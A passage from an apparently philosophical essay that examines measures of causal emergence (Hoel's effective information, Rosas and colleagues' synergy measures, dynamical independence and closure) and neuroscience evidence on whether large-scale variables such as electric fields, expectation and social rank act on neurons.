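We can group states 1 to 3 into a macro-state A and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B to B. Because the starting state fully determines the next one, the EI is 1 bit when the experimenter sets A and B equally often. The coarser description has a higher EI than the complete one, which Hoel and his colleagues call causal emergence.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses this system and explains the result by splitting EI into two factors:

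EI = effectiveness × log₂ n

Here n is the number of states. Effectiveness is 1 if every state leads to a single next state that no other state leads to. Randomness lowers it, and so does convergence, where several states lead to the same one. In the example, grouping lowers log₂ n from 2 to 1 but raises effectiveness from 0.41 to 1. Grouping can also raise the score of a system that has convergence but no randomness. One of Hoel's examples, a network of six logic gates, scores 2.43 bits in full detail and 3 bits after grouping.

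Hoel compares this to sending messages over a noisy line. Suppose we send 12 binary digits by choosing starting states, and the receiver sees only the next states. If each of the four states stands for a different pair of digits, the message takes six steps, but many digits arrive wrong. If we use only A and B, the message takes 12 steps, and every digit arrives correctly. Hoel sees a macro-description as an error-correcting code of this kind, and concludes that "higher scales can have causal influence above and beyond the microscale".

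### The same interventions at both scales

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks this conclusion comes from comparing two different experiments. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, makes the point with an eight-state system, but it applies equally to the one above. To set A half the time without favouring any of its members, the experimenter has to set states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each, and state 4 half the time. The calculation for the full description instead had her set every state a quarter of the time. If we use the same settings for both descriptions, they get the same score:

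| How often she sets states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Information in the full description | Information after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| ⅙, ⅙, ⅙, ½ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the second row, uncertainty about the full next state is 1.79 bits. Knowing the starting state reduces this to 0.79 bits on average, so it provides 1 bit of information. The extra information came from setting state 4 more often, not from the grouping. In other systems, the full description can provide more information than the grouped one under the same settings, but never less, because the micro-state determines the macro-state.

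Hoel's comparison with noisy communication lines leads to the same result. A line's capacity is the most information it can carry with the best choice of inputs. This system's capacity is 1 bit, and the full description reaches it with the settings in the second row. Hoel writes that choosing a macro-model "warps" the distribution of interventions.

In *a primer on causal emergence*, a post on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel replies that Aaronson's rule would be absurd in practice. To measure how strongly a light switch affects a bulb, we would have to count the microscopic arrangements that make up "up" and "down", then set the switch to each position in proportion to its count. Nobody tests a switch this way, and a trial that randomizes patients between two treatments doesn't randomize their molecules evenly either.

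Hoel is right that the large-scale experiment is sensible, but that doesn't make its score comparable with the score of a different experiment. The scores would have to be comparable if EI measured how much causal power exists at each scale. A referee of *Causal Emergence* (Eberhardt and Lee, 2022), a later critique, took a middle position in a report that the journal published. The referee saw nothing wrong with separate uniform interventions for studying a mechanism in itself, but thought they restrict the measure to that use because they ignore how often a system is actually in each state.

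Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee trace the problem to the same source, a uniform distribution that is "extraneous to the system under investigation". They also object that Hoel's macro-interventions can be ambiguous. Suppose we change the example so that state 3 jumps to state 4 with probability 0.3 and otherwise moves at random among the first three. Grouping states 1 to 3 as A and leaving state 4 as B still raises the EI, from 0.69 to 0.76 bits. But setting the system to A now has no single effect, because the chance of reaching B on the next step is 30% if the experimenter uses state 3 and zero if she uses 1 or 2. Hoel's method averages over the three states to get 10%. Raising total cholesterol is ambiguous in the same way, because the effect depends on which kind of cholesterol rises.

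Their other objection concerns time. An investigator who wants a coarse model of what happens over two time steps could group the states and then combine the steps, or combine the steps and then group the states. Under Hoel's definition, the two procedures can give different models, so the causal description may depend on the order of the calculation.

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, objects on more philosophical grounds to the claim that grouping micro-states increases causal power. Setting the system to macro-state A also sets it to micro-state 1, 2 or 3, so every intervention on the macro-state is also an intervention on the micro-state. If grouping increased causal power, something at the micro-level should change too, but only the description changes. Dewhurst accepts that the grouped description can be more informative and that the pattern it picks out is real,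 but he thinks this provides a better causal explanation, not new causal powers.

That seems the right conclusion about EI. In the four-state system, the differences among states 1 to 3 have no effect on what happens next, which Woodward calls conditional irrelevance. This is an objective feature of the system, and it does make A and B good variables. An experimenter who can make only one yes-or-no choice would do well to choose between A and B, but A has no influence that its members lack.

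The result also depends on the micro-description being noisy or convergent. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey of this research, treats the physics of gases as a typical case of causal emergence, contrasting the random behaviour of molecules with exact equations for pressure and temperature. In classical mechanics, however, the exact state of the molecules in an isolated gas fixes both the next state and the previous one, so effectiveness is already 1 and no grouping can raise it. Hoel accepts that causal emergence would be impossible in such a system, and regards it as an open question whether fundamental physics works this way. If it does, any causal emergence in a model of neurons comes from what the model leaves out, such as the exact motion of ions.

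### Spreading the credit over many scales

Hoel then relied less on EI. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) examines eight measures proposed by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, and finds that all of them score higher at the macro-scale in a noisy model. It acknowledges that EI itself is no higher at the macro-scale when the interventions match how often the states naturally occur, as Aaronson argued.

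Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, starts from two ideas that most such measures share. A cause is sufficient to the extent that the effect follows it, and necessary to the extent that the effect would not occur without it. Hoel measures general versions of these, called determinism and specificity, and combines them:

score = determinism + specificity − 1

This is the old effectiveness, or EI without the factor for the number of states. Hoel no longer looks for a single best scale. He follows a path of coarser and coarser groupings and credits each one with whatever it adds to the score. For the original four-state system, one such path gives:

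| States grouped together | Information (bits) | Maximum possible, log₂ n | Score | Added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |

The full description accounts for 0.41, and the two groupings account for the rest. Hoel calls a system more complex when the gains are spread more evenly over the steps. He thinks this approach handles the exclusion argument better than his earlier theory, in which the scale with the highest EI excluded all the others. In the newer theory, the macro-scale adds to the causal work of the micro-scale instead of replacing it.

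Hoel also says that the new version no longer depends on uniform interventions, and that it can detect emergence even when the interventions at the two scales match. This is true of the four-state system. If we set the four states with probabilities ⅙, ⅙, ⅙ and ½, the full description scores 0.5 and the grouped one still scores 1. Both carry exactly 1 bit of information, and their scores differ only because we divide by the maximum possible, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. The score therefore measures how efficiently a description uses its distinctions, and simply dropping distinctions that make no difference can raise it.

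Dropping the factor for size has another drawback, which Hoel pointed out in 2016. A switch that turns a bulb on and off has an effectiveness of 1, and so does a dial with 256 settings that controls 256 levels of brightness. The dial gives far more control, and its EI is 8 bits, compared with 1 bit for the switch. Hoel's 2025 score is the same for both, although he allows that one can restore the size factor to choose a single scale.

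The path in the table was also arbitrary, since we could have grouped states 1 and 3 first. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, avoid this choice by considering every possible grouping. They credit each grouping with the amount by which it improves on the best of the finer groupings it could have come from. There are 52 ways to group five states and 4,140 ways to group eight, but usually only a few get any credit. In one of their systems, a starting state leads into a cycle of two states, which leads to two end states. Five of the 52 groupings contribute, and the largest contribution comes from the one a person would probably choose, which separates the start, the cycle and the end. They also show how to build systems in which only one of 877 groupings contributes.

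In the four-state system, their method gives 0.41 to the full description, 0.42 to the grouping of states 1 to 3, and 0.17 to each of the three groupings of just two of those states. These add up to 1.35, although the highest possible score is 1. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the contributions need not add up to the maximum. The word "contribution" is therefore misleading, because it suggests shares of a fixed amount of causal work, which these scores cannot be. It is also odd to credit the pair of states 1 and 2 with causal work of its own when the system treats state 3 exactly as it treats them.

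Jansma and Hoel suggest that human freedom requires the psychological scale to add significantly to the causal workings of the brain and body. Their method is still far from able to test this, because it needs the probability of every transition between states, and the largest system they analysed had only 40 states.

### What the parts reveal only together

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, instead ask whether a macro-level feature, chosen in advance, gives information about a system's future that the parts do not give one at a time. Their method needs only that feature and recordings of the system.

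The method first divides the information that two parts give about something else into three kinds. Information is redundant if both parts give it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it is available only to someone who knows both parts. For example, if a safe opens when two switches are in different positions, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help us predict whether the safe will open, but knowing both positions is enough to tell.

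Let V be the macro-level feature, X₁, X₂ and so on the parts, and I(A; B) the number of bits that A reveals about B. A prime marks the later moment. The three quantities, as Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, set them out, are in their simplest form:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; V′)

Δ = the largest value, over parts j, of I(V; Xⱼ′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ′)

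Γ = the largest value, over parts j, of I(V; Xⱼ′)

The criteria are:

- **Causal emergence:** Ψ is above zero, so the feature predicts its own future better than the parts do when we add up their separate predictions.
- **Downward causation:** Δ is above zero, so the feature predicts some part better than the parts do separately.
- **Causal decoupling:** Ψ is above zero and Γ is zero, so the feature predicts its own future but not the future of any single part.

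Each criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a negative result doesn't show that a system lacks the property.

Two bits are enough to illustrate both downward causation and decoupling. Their parity, V, is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ, and all four combinations are equally likely at the start. In system P, the first bit becomes the old parity at each step, and a coin toss sets the second bit. In system Q, one coin toss at each step determines whether both bits flip or neither does.

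| Information, in bits | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Parity about the next parity | 0 | 1 |
| Parity about the next first bit | 1 | 0 |
| Parity about the next second bit | 0 | 0 |
| Either bit alone about any of these | 0 | 0 |
| Ψ | 0 | 1 |
| Δ | 1 | 0 |
| Γ | 1 | 0 |

System P meets the criterion for downward causation, because the parity determines the next first bit while neither bit alone helps predict it. System Q meets the criterion for decoupling, because the parity never changes even though each bit on its own looks like a series of coin tosses.

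### The Game of Life, flocks and monkeys

Rosas and colleagues tried the criteria on three systems. In the Game of Life, they studied collisions between moving patterns such as gliders. The types of pattern present before a collision predicted the types present afterwards better than the cells did individually, so the patterns met the criterion for emergence. This is a useful check, since most people would expect gliders to qualify. It also shows that the criterion is modest, because the patterns met it even though everything in the Game of Life follows from the rule for single cells.

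The second test used a standard computer model of flocking. Ten simulated birds steer towards the centre of the flock, line up with their neighbours and avoid collisions. With no avoidance the birds circle together rigidly, and with strong avoidance they fly almost at random. With moderate avoidance they form a loose flock that keeps changing shape. The macro-level feature was the flock's centre of mass, which met the criterion when avoidance was moderate.

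The third used electrical recordings from the surface of macaques' brains during a reaching task. The macro-level feature was an estimate of the wrist's position, calculated from all the electrodes together, and it too met the criterion for emergence. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2020) also describe this example in a conference abstract with the same title as the paper.

Sas and colleagues set out to correct a practical flaw in the method. If several parts carry the same information, the formula for Ψ subtracts it once for each part. Suppose three birds each reveal the same bit about the flock's next state, and a second bit is available only from all three together. The flock's present state reveals both bits and each bird reveals one, so Ψ is 2 − 3 = −1, and the criterion misses the emergent bit. The problem gets worse as the number of parts grows, and it is especially serious in biology,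 where many parts often carry the same information.

Sas and colleagues add back the information that Ψ has subtracted too often. For n parts, their simplest correction adds n − 1 times the information that all the parts share. In the example, this is 2 × 1, which raises Ψ from −1 to the correct value of 1. Further corrections deal with information that only some of the parts share, but they require more calculation. The corrected measures detected emergence in both simulated and real flocking data. They require a formula for shared information, and researchers haven't agreed on which of the many proposed formulas to use. Sas and colleagues report that the alternatives tend to give similar results in practice.

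### Is joint prediction causation by a whole?

The parity of the bits in system P predicts the first bit's next value, which neither bit predicts alone. Each bit is still a cause of that value on Woodward's account. If an experimenter holds the second bit at 0 and changes the first from 0 to 1, the first bit's next value also changes from 0 to 1. Observation alone doesn't reveal this effect because the other bit varies at random and reverses it half the time. So Δ doesn't show that the effect comes from the whole and not from the parts.

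Parity is a cause in Woodward's sense too, because changing it changes the first bit at the next step. But it does nothing that the two bits don't do jointly. Rosas and colleagues build this into their theory by requiring that the macro-level feature give no information about the future beyond what the complete micro-state gives. A positive result therefore can't be evidence of strong emergence, or of a gap in the laws for the parts. In system Q, the "decoupled" parity stays constant because one coin acts on both bits, which is an ordinary cause at the level of the parts.

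The result also depends on what counts as a part. We can describe system P equally well by its parity and its second bit, since together they determine the first bit. If we treat these as the parts, parity alone perfectly predicts the next value of the first bit, and the synergy disappears. This matters more for brain recordings than for birds, which are obvious units. An electrode on the surface of the brain picks up the combined activity of a great many neurons, so a comparison with single electrodes leaves out the smallest relevant parts.

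Another difficulty is that Ψ, Δ and Γ are calculated from observed correlations. A wrist is usually close to where it was a moment ago, so any good estimate of its position will predict its own next value, even if the estimate is only a readout with no effect on the neurons. To find out whether the pattern it tracks affects the neurons, researchers would have to change the pattern and see what the neurons did. Sas and colleagues themselves warn that information measures capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms. Hoel similarly objects that the amount of information these measures find can depend on how much the system happened to vary during the recording.

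The approach does find information about how a system changes over time that its parts do not provide separately, as the review *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) describes. If the monkey result is right, a researcher who studied each electrode on its own would miss some of the information about movement in the recordings. This counts against studying the parts in isolation, but not against explaining the whole by the parts and their relations.

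### Self-contained descriptions

A further group of measures asks whether someone who follows only the macro-level could predict it just as well as someone who also knew all the details. Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth call a macro-level process with this property dynamically independent, in *Dynamical independence* (2021). If X is the history of the micro-states and V the history of the macro-states, the condition is

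I(X; V′ | V) = 0

In words, once we know the macro-level history, the micro-level history gives no further information about the next macro-state. This is a probabilistic version of Carroll and Parola's test of a coarse-graining. When the condition fails, the left side of the equation measures the failure in bits, so it can also rank descriptions that are only approximately independent.

Grouping the original four-state system into A and B passes the test of dynamical independence, because knowing which of states 1 to 3 the system is in doesn't help predict whether it will be in A or B next. The altered version fails because only state 3 can lead from A to B. If the system is equally likely to be in any of the three states of A, learning which one gives about 0.18 bits of information about the next macro-state. This grouping scored better on effective information despite its ambiguity, so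 dynamical independence seems a better guide to whether A is a good variable.

Fernando Rosas and another group of colleagues developed a related idea in *Software in the natural world* (2024). A programmer can usually work out what a program will do next from its current state, without knowing the voltages in the chip. Rosas and his colleagues look for natural processes that are self-contained in the same way, and the condition they call informational closure is essentially Barnett and Seth's.

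The paper also defines computational closure by comparing the simplest machine that could predict the micro-level process with the simplest one that could predict the macro-level process. Each machine puts histories that lead to the same predictions into one class and describes how the process moves between classes. The macro-level is computationally closed if we can get its machine by merging classes in the micro-level machine.

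In the original four-state system, histories that end in state 1, 2 or 3 all lead to the same predictions, so the micro-level machine has only two classes, which are A and B. This is a more convincing reason to group the states than a high EI, because it follows from the system's own rules and doesn't depend on how often an experimenter sets each state.

Computational closure is the weaker condition. In the altered system, the predictions from state 3 differ from those from states 1 and 2, so the micro-level machine has three classes. We can still merge two of them to get the macro-level machine, even though knowing the exact micro-state would improve our predictions of the macro-level.

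McKenzie uses closure to say when a level of nature is well defined, which fits Woodward's sense of levels as independent sets of variables. But Hoel points out that a description can pass such tests without doing any causal work. If we group all four states into one macro-state, we can predict with certainty that the system will be in it next, and knowing the micro-state doesn't improve the prediction. Parity in system P also passes, because nothing predicts its next value. So besides closure, we need evidence that the macro-level variable makes a difference to something.

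*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) combines the two approaches. On its account, closure ensures that a macro-level model represents the micro-level dynamics faithfully, and effective information then measures a property of that model. A useful macro-state must also be a good enough substitute for the micro-states it summarizes, which rules out grouping everything into one. In his 2025 calculations, Hoel likewise discards groupings that misrepresent the micro-level dynamics. Jansma and Hoel keep these groupings because they found that excluding them made no significant difference to their results.

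A person's psychology is unlikely to be fully closed. If the student's were, then once we knew her thoughts and intentions so far, nothing about her neurons could improve our predictions of what she would think next. But a small stroke or a missed night's sleep can change what she thinks next, and neither is a thought or an intention. At best, psychology might be nearly closed for most of an ordinary day, just as a program's behaviour is predictable until a chip overheats.

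| Measure | What goes into it | What counts as emergence | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective information | The probability of every transition, with all states set equally often at each scale | The grouped description carries more bits than the full one | That a macro-state has any influence beyond that of its micro-states |
| The 2025 scores of Hoel and of Jansma and Hoel | The probability of every transition | A grouping uses a larger share of its possible information than finer ones do | How a fixed amount of causal work divides among scales |
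| Ψ, Δ and Γ (Rosas and colleagues; corrected Ψ from Sas and colleagues) | Recordings of the parts, and a macro-level feature chosen in advance | The feature predicts more than the parts do separately | That the feature is a cause, or does more than the parts do jointly |
| Dynamical independence | The histories of the micro-level and the macro-level | Micro-level detail doesn't improve predictions of the macro-level | That the macro-level variable affects anything |
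| Computational closure | The simplest predictive machine for each level | Merging classes in the micro-level machine gives the macro-level one | That micro-level detail is irrelevant, or that the macro-level variable affects anything |

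## How brain-wide and bodily conditions affect single neurons

Some researchers change a large-scale variable and see how neurons respond, rather than calculating scores from recordings. They have tried this with the electric field around neurons, attention, the expectation of pain relief and an animal's rank in its group.

### Electric fields in slices of cortex

When many neurons are active together, the currents through their membranes add up to a weak electric field in the surrounding tissue. This field slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of other neurons, an effect called ephaptic coupling. For decades most neuroscientists thought it too weak to matter. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (Hunt and MacIver, 2026) traces this view largely to Karl Lashley, who in 1951 reported putting metal pins and strips of gold foil into the visual cortex of monkeys. The metal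 should have disrupted any field, yet the monkeys could see as well as before. Hunt and MacIver, who favour the idea that fields are the basis of consciousness, reply that metal in a few places would not have removed a field that extends all through the tissue. If so, Lashley's result was inconclusive, but that is not evidence that fields have any effect.

Better evidence came from slices of ferret cortex kept alive in a dish. Neurons in these slices alternate between bursts of activity and silence in a slow rhythm like that of deep sleep. In *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*, Fröhlich and McCormick (2010) applied fields about as strong as those in a living brain. According to *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity*, steady fields of 0.5 to 4 volts per metre shortened the silent periods, so the bursts came more often.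 Alternating fields made the rhythm more regular when they matched its natural frequency. Fields the researchers had recorded in a living animal also strengthened the rhythm, as *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights* describes.

In the most informative part of the experiment, equipment monitored the slice and applied a feedback field that depended on its activity at that moment. A field that reinforced the slice's own field made the rhythm stronger and more regular, while one of the same strength but opposite polarity disrupted it. In Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out*, McCormick compares the reinforcing field's effect to a football crowd that hears a recording of cheering and cheers along with it. The opposing field is a little like a voltage clamp, because it works against the slice's own field while the neurons go on producing currents.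 Together, these results are good evidence that neurons and the field affect each other in a loop.

Fröhlich and McCormick also used a computer model to show how the loop could work. In the model, the field changes the voltage of each neuron very slightly, but it does so in many connected neurons at once. The neurons then excite one another through their synapses, which amplifies the effect. This explanation involves only membranes, currents and synapses.

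Another group studied single cells in slices of rat cortex, using up to 12 fine glass electrodes at a time. They blocked the synapses with drugs, so the field was the only likely influence. It changed the membrane voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, and a resting cell needs a rise of about 25 millivolts to fire, so the field never made a resting cell fire. But when a steady current kept a cell firing two to four times a second, the field shifted the timing of the impulses without changing their number. Such a small voltage change can shift the timing because a cell that takes 100 milliseconds to rise the last 10 millivolts will fire about 5 milliseconds early if it gets an extra half a millivolt.

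The shifts were small. For a field that alternated once a second, the results imply that cells fired about 9% more often than average at the most favourable moment in the cycle when the field strength was 0.7 V/m, and about 29% more often at 5.9 V/m. These estimates assume that the chance of firing rises and falls smoothly over each cycle. At 30 cycles a second, only the strongest field had a detectable effect.

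Electric fields can also carry a rhythm between pieces of tissue not connected by synapses. Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, found that slow activity in one column of cortex altered the rhythm of a disconnected neighbour, but only if their layers lined up. Comparing aligned and misaligned layers is a useful control, since chemicals leaking across the gap should have had an effect whichever way the layers faced. An electric field has a direction, so its effect on a neuron depends on the neuron's orientation.

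### Fields in living brains

Results from living brains are mixed, partly because researchers use very different field strengths. *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains alpha oscillations* reports that fields below 0.5 V/m changed the timing of neurons in three ferrets. *Low frequency transcranial electrical stimulation does not entrain sleep rhythms* reports a negative result from people with electrodes inside their skulls. The current applied to the scalp produced a field of at most 0.16 V/m at those electrodes, which may be too weak. For comparison:

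| Preparation | Field, V/m | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ferret slices | 0.5 and above | Slow rhythm changed |
| Rat slices, synapses blocked | 0.7 and above | Impulses shifted in time |
| Living ferrets | Below 0.5 | Impulses shifted in time |
| Behaving rats | 1 and above | Firing rates changed, but not the larger rhythm |
| Sleeping people | 0.16 at most | No effect on sleep rhythms |

The brain's own electric fields reach roughly 1 to 2 V/m during some strong rhythms, which is probably enough to shift when some neurons fire. But all the fields in the table were applied externally. It is hard to determine what the brain's own field does during a task, when synapses are also active.

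Pinotsis and Miller (2023), in *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, claim to have done this. They reanalysed recordings from two monkeys that had to remember one of six directions for three-quarters of a second and then look that way. The monkeys had 32 electrodes in each of two areas that control eye movements, the frontal and supplementary eye fields. Pinotsis and Miller compare the brain's electric field to an orchestra conductor and, borrowing Haken's term, suggest that it enslaves the neurons.

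Pinotsis and Miller fitted a model of neural activity to the recordings, then calculated the field that such activity would produce. They did not manipulate the field. In one test, they let the field influence the neurons in their model. This improved the fit for four of the six directions in the frontal area and two of the six in the other. They think the model overfitted the data in the remaining cases, where it implied very large effects of the field.

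Their other test used Granger causality, which measures whether one variable improves predictions of another beyond what the second variable's own past provides. Because a field spreads almost instantly, they used neighbouring places instead of earlier and later times. Moving along a line of electrodes, they tested whether the field at the places already covered helped to predict neural activity at the next one. For one direction, the score was 7.83 from field to activity and 0.04 from activity to field. They conclude that "the electric field drives the neural activity."

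This conclusion does not follow, because a summary of the activity could produce the same asymmetry even if it had no effects. Suppose the activity at three neighbouring places is 2, 5 and 8, and we record their average, 5, at the middle place. The first two activities and the average are enough to work out the third exactly, since 3 × 5 − 2 − 5 = 8. The average helps predict the third activity because it was calculated partly from that activity. A calculated field is a more complicated sum, but it also includes contributions from places further along the line. The field also varies smoothly, so its neighbouring values already predict it well, and activity adds little. The scores are therefore weak evidence about which variable affects which.

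In *Ephaptic coupling can explain variability in neural activity*, Pinotsis and Miller (2026) argue that changes in the field partly explain why the brain's activity differs from one trial of a task to the next. They again rely on a modelled field. According to MIT News, they hope doctors could one day treat faulty circuits by manipulating fields. The best test of their theory would be to cancel or alter the field while a monkey is remembering a direction. If the monkey then looked the wrong way, their case would be much stronger.

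Better models would also help. Most treat the neurons' membranes and the field outside them separately, which leaves out part of the loop between them. In *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, Jæger and Tveito (2026) instead solve the equations for the inside of the cell, the membrane and the surrounding space together.

### Is a field a higher level?

An electric field extends over thousands of neurons and depends on their combined activity, so it resembles a state of the whole. But the neurons produce the field and are not parts of it, and it acts on each membrane by the ordinary laws of electricity. Wedgwood and colleagues list this effect, called ephaptic coupling, alongside synapses and gap junctions as one of the ways cells interact.

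The same effect can occur between two cells. The Scientist's *Neurons Talk Without Synapses* describes neighbouring neurons in a fruit fly's antenna that silence each other through their electric fields, which helps the fly to process smells. Here individual cells affect each other, so this isn't a case of the brain acting on its parts. When thousands of neurons contribute, their fields add together. The whole field's influence on one neuron is therefore the combined influence of the cells that produce it, as with the audience that claps in unison.

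The field is one more physical part of the system, but its strength may still be a useful higher-level variable in Woodward's sense. Many different arrangements of distant currents would produce the same field at a given membrane, and which of them produced it wouldn't matter to that cell. An experimenter can also apply a field from outside, regardless of what a particular neuron is doing, so the field and the neuron's activity are distinct enough to be cause and effect. But like a membrane's voltage, the field doesn't cause the currents and charges that produce it at that instant.

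### Attention as a signal between areas

Neuroscientists often call attention a "top-down" influence, and Schmietendorf gives its effect on neurons' firing as an example of causation between levels. In 1985 Jeffrey Moran and Robert Desimone recorded from neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex, while monkeys looked at a screen. In the small region to which a neuron responded, they showed one object that normally made it fire strongly and another that did not. When the monkey attended to the second object, the neuron responded much less to the first, although the image on the monkey's eye had not changed.

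So the state of the animal affects single cells. In 2003, Tirin Moore and Katherine Armstrong found one of the routes by which this happens. They passed a weak current into the frontal eye field, which Pinotsis and Miller also studied. A stronger current would have made the monkey look at a particular place. The weak current left its eyes still but strengthened the response of V4 neurons to objects at that place, much as attention does.

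The frontal eye field and V4 are connected by nerve fibres in both directions, and neither is part of the other. "Top-down" here means that signals run from brain areas concerned with goals to areas closer to the senses, so this is influence between parts of the brain. If attention instead belongs to the whole animal and includes the change in V4, then that change is part of attending at that moment, not an effect of it.

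### Expecting less pain

The placebo effect is a better example of something psychological acting on neurons, because researchers can change people's expectations by changing what they tell them. In 1978 Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and Howard Fields studied patients who had just had wisdom teeth removed. Each patient received injections three and four hours after surgery, without knowing whether they contained a placebo or naloxone, a drug that blocks the receptors for morphine and the body's own opioids.

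Patients who got naloxone first reported more pain than those who got the placebo first. The researchers then divided the placebo group into responders, whose pain had fallen or stayed the same, and nonresponders, whose pain had risen. When both groups received naloxone as their second injection, it increased pain only in the responders. This suggests that expecting relief had released natural opioids and that naloxone blocked them.

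Later experiments complicated the result. In 1983 Richard Gracely and colleagues reported that naloxone could increase pain after dental surgery even without a placebo response, and that a placebo could still relieve pain after naloxone. In 1999 Martina Amanzio and Fabrizio Benedetti found that the chemistry of the placebo response depends on past experience. Naloxone blocked the response in volunteers used to getting relief from morphine, but not in those used to ketorolac, a painkiller that does not act on opioid receptors.

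Giving naloxone helps show part of how expectation affects pain, but it does not directly manipulate expectation. Hiding an injection comes closer to doing so. Levine and Gordon compared injections that patients could see with painkillers that a machine gave without their knowledge. A visible injection of salt water relieved pain about as well as 6 to 8 milligrams of hidden morphine. Patients' beliefs about the injection therefore had a large effect on how much pain they reported.

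In 2024 Chong Chen, Grégory Scherrer and colleagues traced part of a circuit in mice through which expecting relief reduces pain. They trained mice to expect relief from a hot floor when they moved to a second chamber, then made both floors equally hot. The trained mice still preferred the second chamber and showed fewer signs of pain there. Meanwhile, cells that run from the anterior cingulate cortex to the pontine nuclei, in the brainstem, became more active. Silencing this pathway disrupted the relief, and activating it relieved pain in mice that had no reason to expect relief.

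The lower-level explanation of placebo relief is therefore that words or past experience change activity in the cortex. The cortex then sends signals to the brainstem and releases opioids or other substances, which change how neurons respond to an injury. An expectation comes before its effect, and many of the neurons it affects are probably not among those that realize it, so this is influence over time between different groups of cells.

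Expectation is still a cause in Woodward's sense, but "expecting relief", like total cholesterol, may be too coarse a variable for some purposes. It predicts less pain fairly well, whether someone learned to expect relief from morphine or from ketorolac. It doesn't predict whether naloxone will remove the effect, because that depends on how the person learned to expect relief.

### Rank in a group of monkeys

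Michael Raleigh, Michael McGuire and colleagues studied both directions of Woodward's loop between rank and serotonin in vervet monkeys. In 1984 they reported that dominant males had about twice as much serotonin in their blood as other males. Serotonin fell in males that lost dominance and rose in males that gained it.

To test the opposite direction, from serotonin to rank, researchers in 1991 removed the dominant male monkey from each of 12 groups and picked one of the two remaining males at random. When they gave him a drug that increased serotonin activity, such as fluoxetine, he became dominant in every case, and when they gave him one that reduced it, the other male did. The males that rose in rank first became friendlier towards the females in the group. So the drug seems to have worked through ordinary social behaviour, with changes in the monkey's neurons altering how he treated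 the group, and the group's response altering his rank.

The evidence for an effect of rank on the brain is less direct, because serotonin in the blood hardly enters the brain. Changing a monkey's rank also changes much else, including how often it fights and how well it eats. In 2016, Noah Snyder-Mackler, Jenny Tung and colleagues published an experiment that controlled rank better, although it measured immune cells rather than neurons. They introduced 45 female rhesus macaques one at a time into new groups of five, and females introduced earlier usually ranked higher. The researchers later rearranged the groups, which changed many of the females' ranks, and gene activity in their immune cells changed with rank.

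Rank is an unusual variable because no description of one monkey's brain and body could include it. A monkey can move up because a rival dies, but her rank affects her only through events that reach her, such as a threat, a bite, more food or the sight of a neighbour backing away. These events alter her nerve signals and hormones, which then affect her cells. A biologist who recorded every signal that reached the monkey could in principle explain the changes in her cells without mentioning rank. But without rank, the biologist would have trouble explaining why so many different events had similar effects in different animals.

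### Measures of emergence in unconscious people

In 2023 Andrea Luppi and colleagues, including Mediano and Rosas, used a measure of emergence to compare brain scans of 22 patients with chronic disorders of consciousness after severe brain injury with scans of healthy volunteers. For pairs of brain regions, they calculated how much information about the pair's next state was available only from both regions together, and found less of it in the patients. When they put the patients' damaged connections into a computer model of the brain, the model showed a similar decrease.

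Luppi and colleagues also studied about 15 volunteers before, during and after propofol anaesthesia. A related measure of how well brain regions combine information fell during anaesthesia and recovered afterwards, mainly in a set of regions called the default mode network. The measure was also low in many of the same regions in the brain-injured patients.

These findings may help doctors tell which patients are conscious, but they are not evidence that consciousness or any other state of the whole brain acts on neurons. The scans measured blood oxygen about once every two seconds, and the "parts" were regions that each contain millions of neurons. The clearest causes in these studies are at the lower level. Propofol binds to receptors on neurons and strengthens their response to an inhibitory chemical, and brain injury cuts connections. In both cases, a change in the parts lowered the large-scale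 measure, which is upward causation.

### What a complete description would include

Electric fields, expectations and probably social rank all affect cells. Each is a variable that describes more than a single cell, so they count as downward causes on Woodward's definition. A description of the neurons that listed only impulses and synapses would leave out the field, and one that covered only a single monkey's brain would leave out the rest of the troop. But we can add the field to the first description and the signals that reach the monkey to the second, and both additions are physical.

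As with the flatworms, to show an influence that even the fuller description missed, researchers would have to find two cases with the same physical state and surroundings that still behaved differently. Nobody can measure a brain completely enough to rule this out, but these experiments give no reason to expect it. Where researchers have followed an effect in detail, they have found currents, nerve fibres, receptors or hormones that could carry it. They have not yet traced some routes, such as those from rank to the brain, but these gaps in their knowledge of the parts are not evidence that the parts are behaving unusually.

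## Can neural states alone explain thoughts and intentions?

Suppose researchers could record everything that happens in the student's brain as she decides to raise her arm. Whether the recording would explain her decision depends on three questions that are easy to run together:

- Do neural states fix mental states? If they do, two people whose whole brains are in exactly the same state must have the same thoughts and intentions.
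- Does a neural description explain behaviour? It might let us calculate that her arm will go up without helping us to understand why.
- Can we do without the mental description? Even a good neural explanation might leave out something that "she wanted to ask a question" captures.

### Lesions, electrodes and identity

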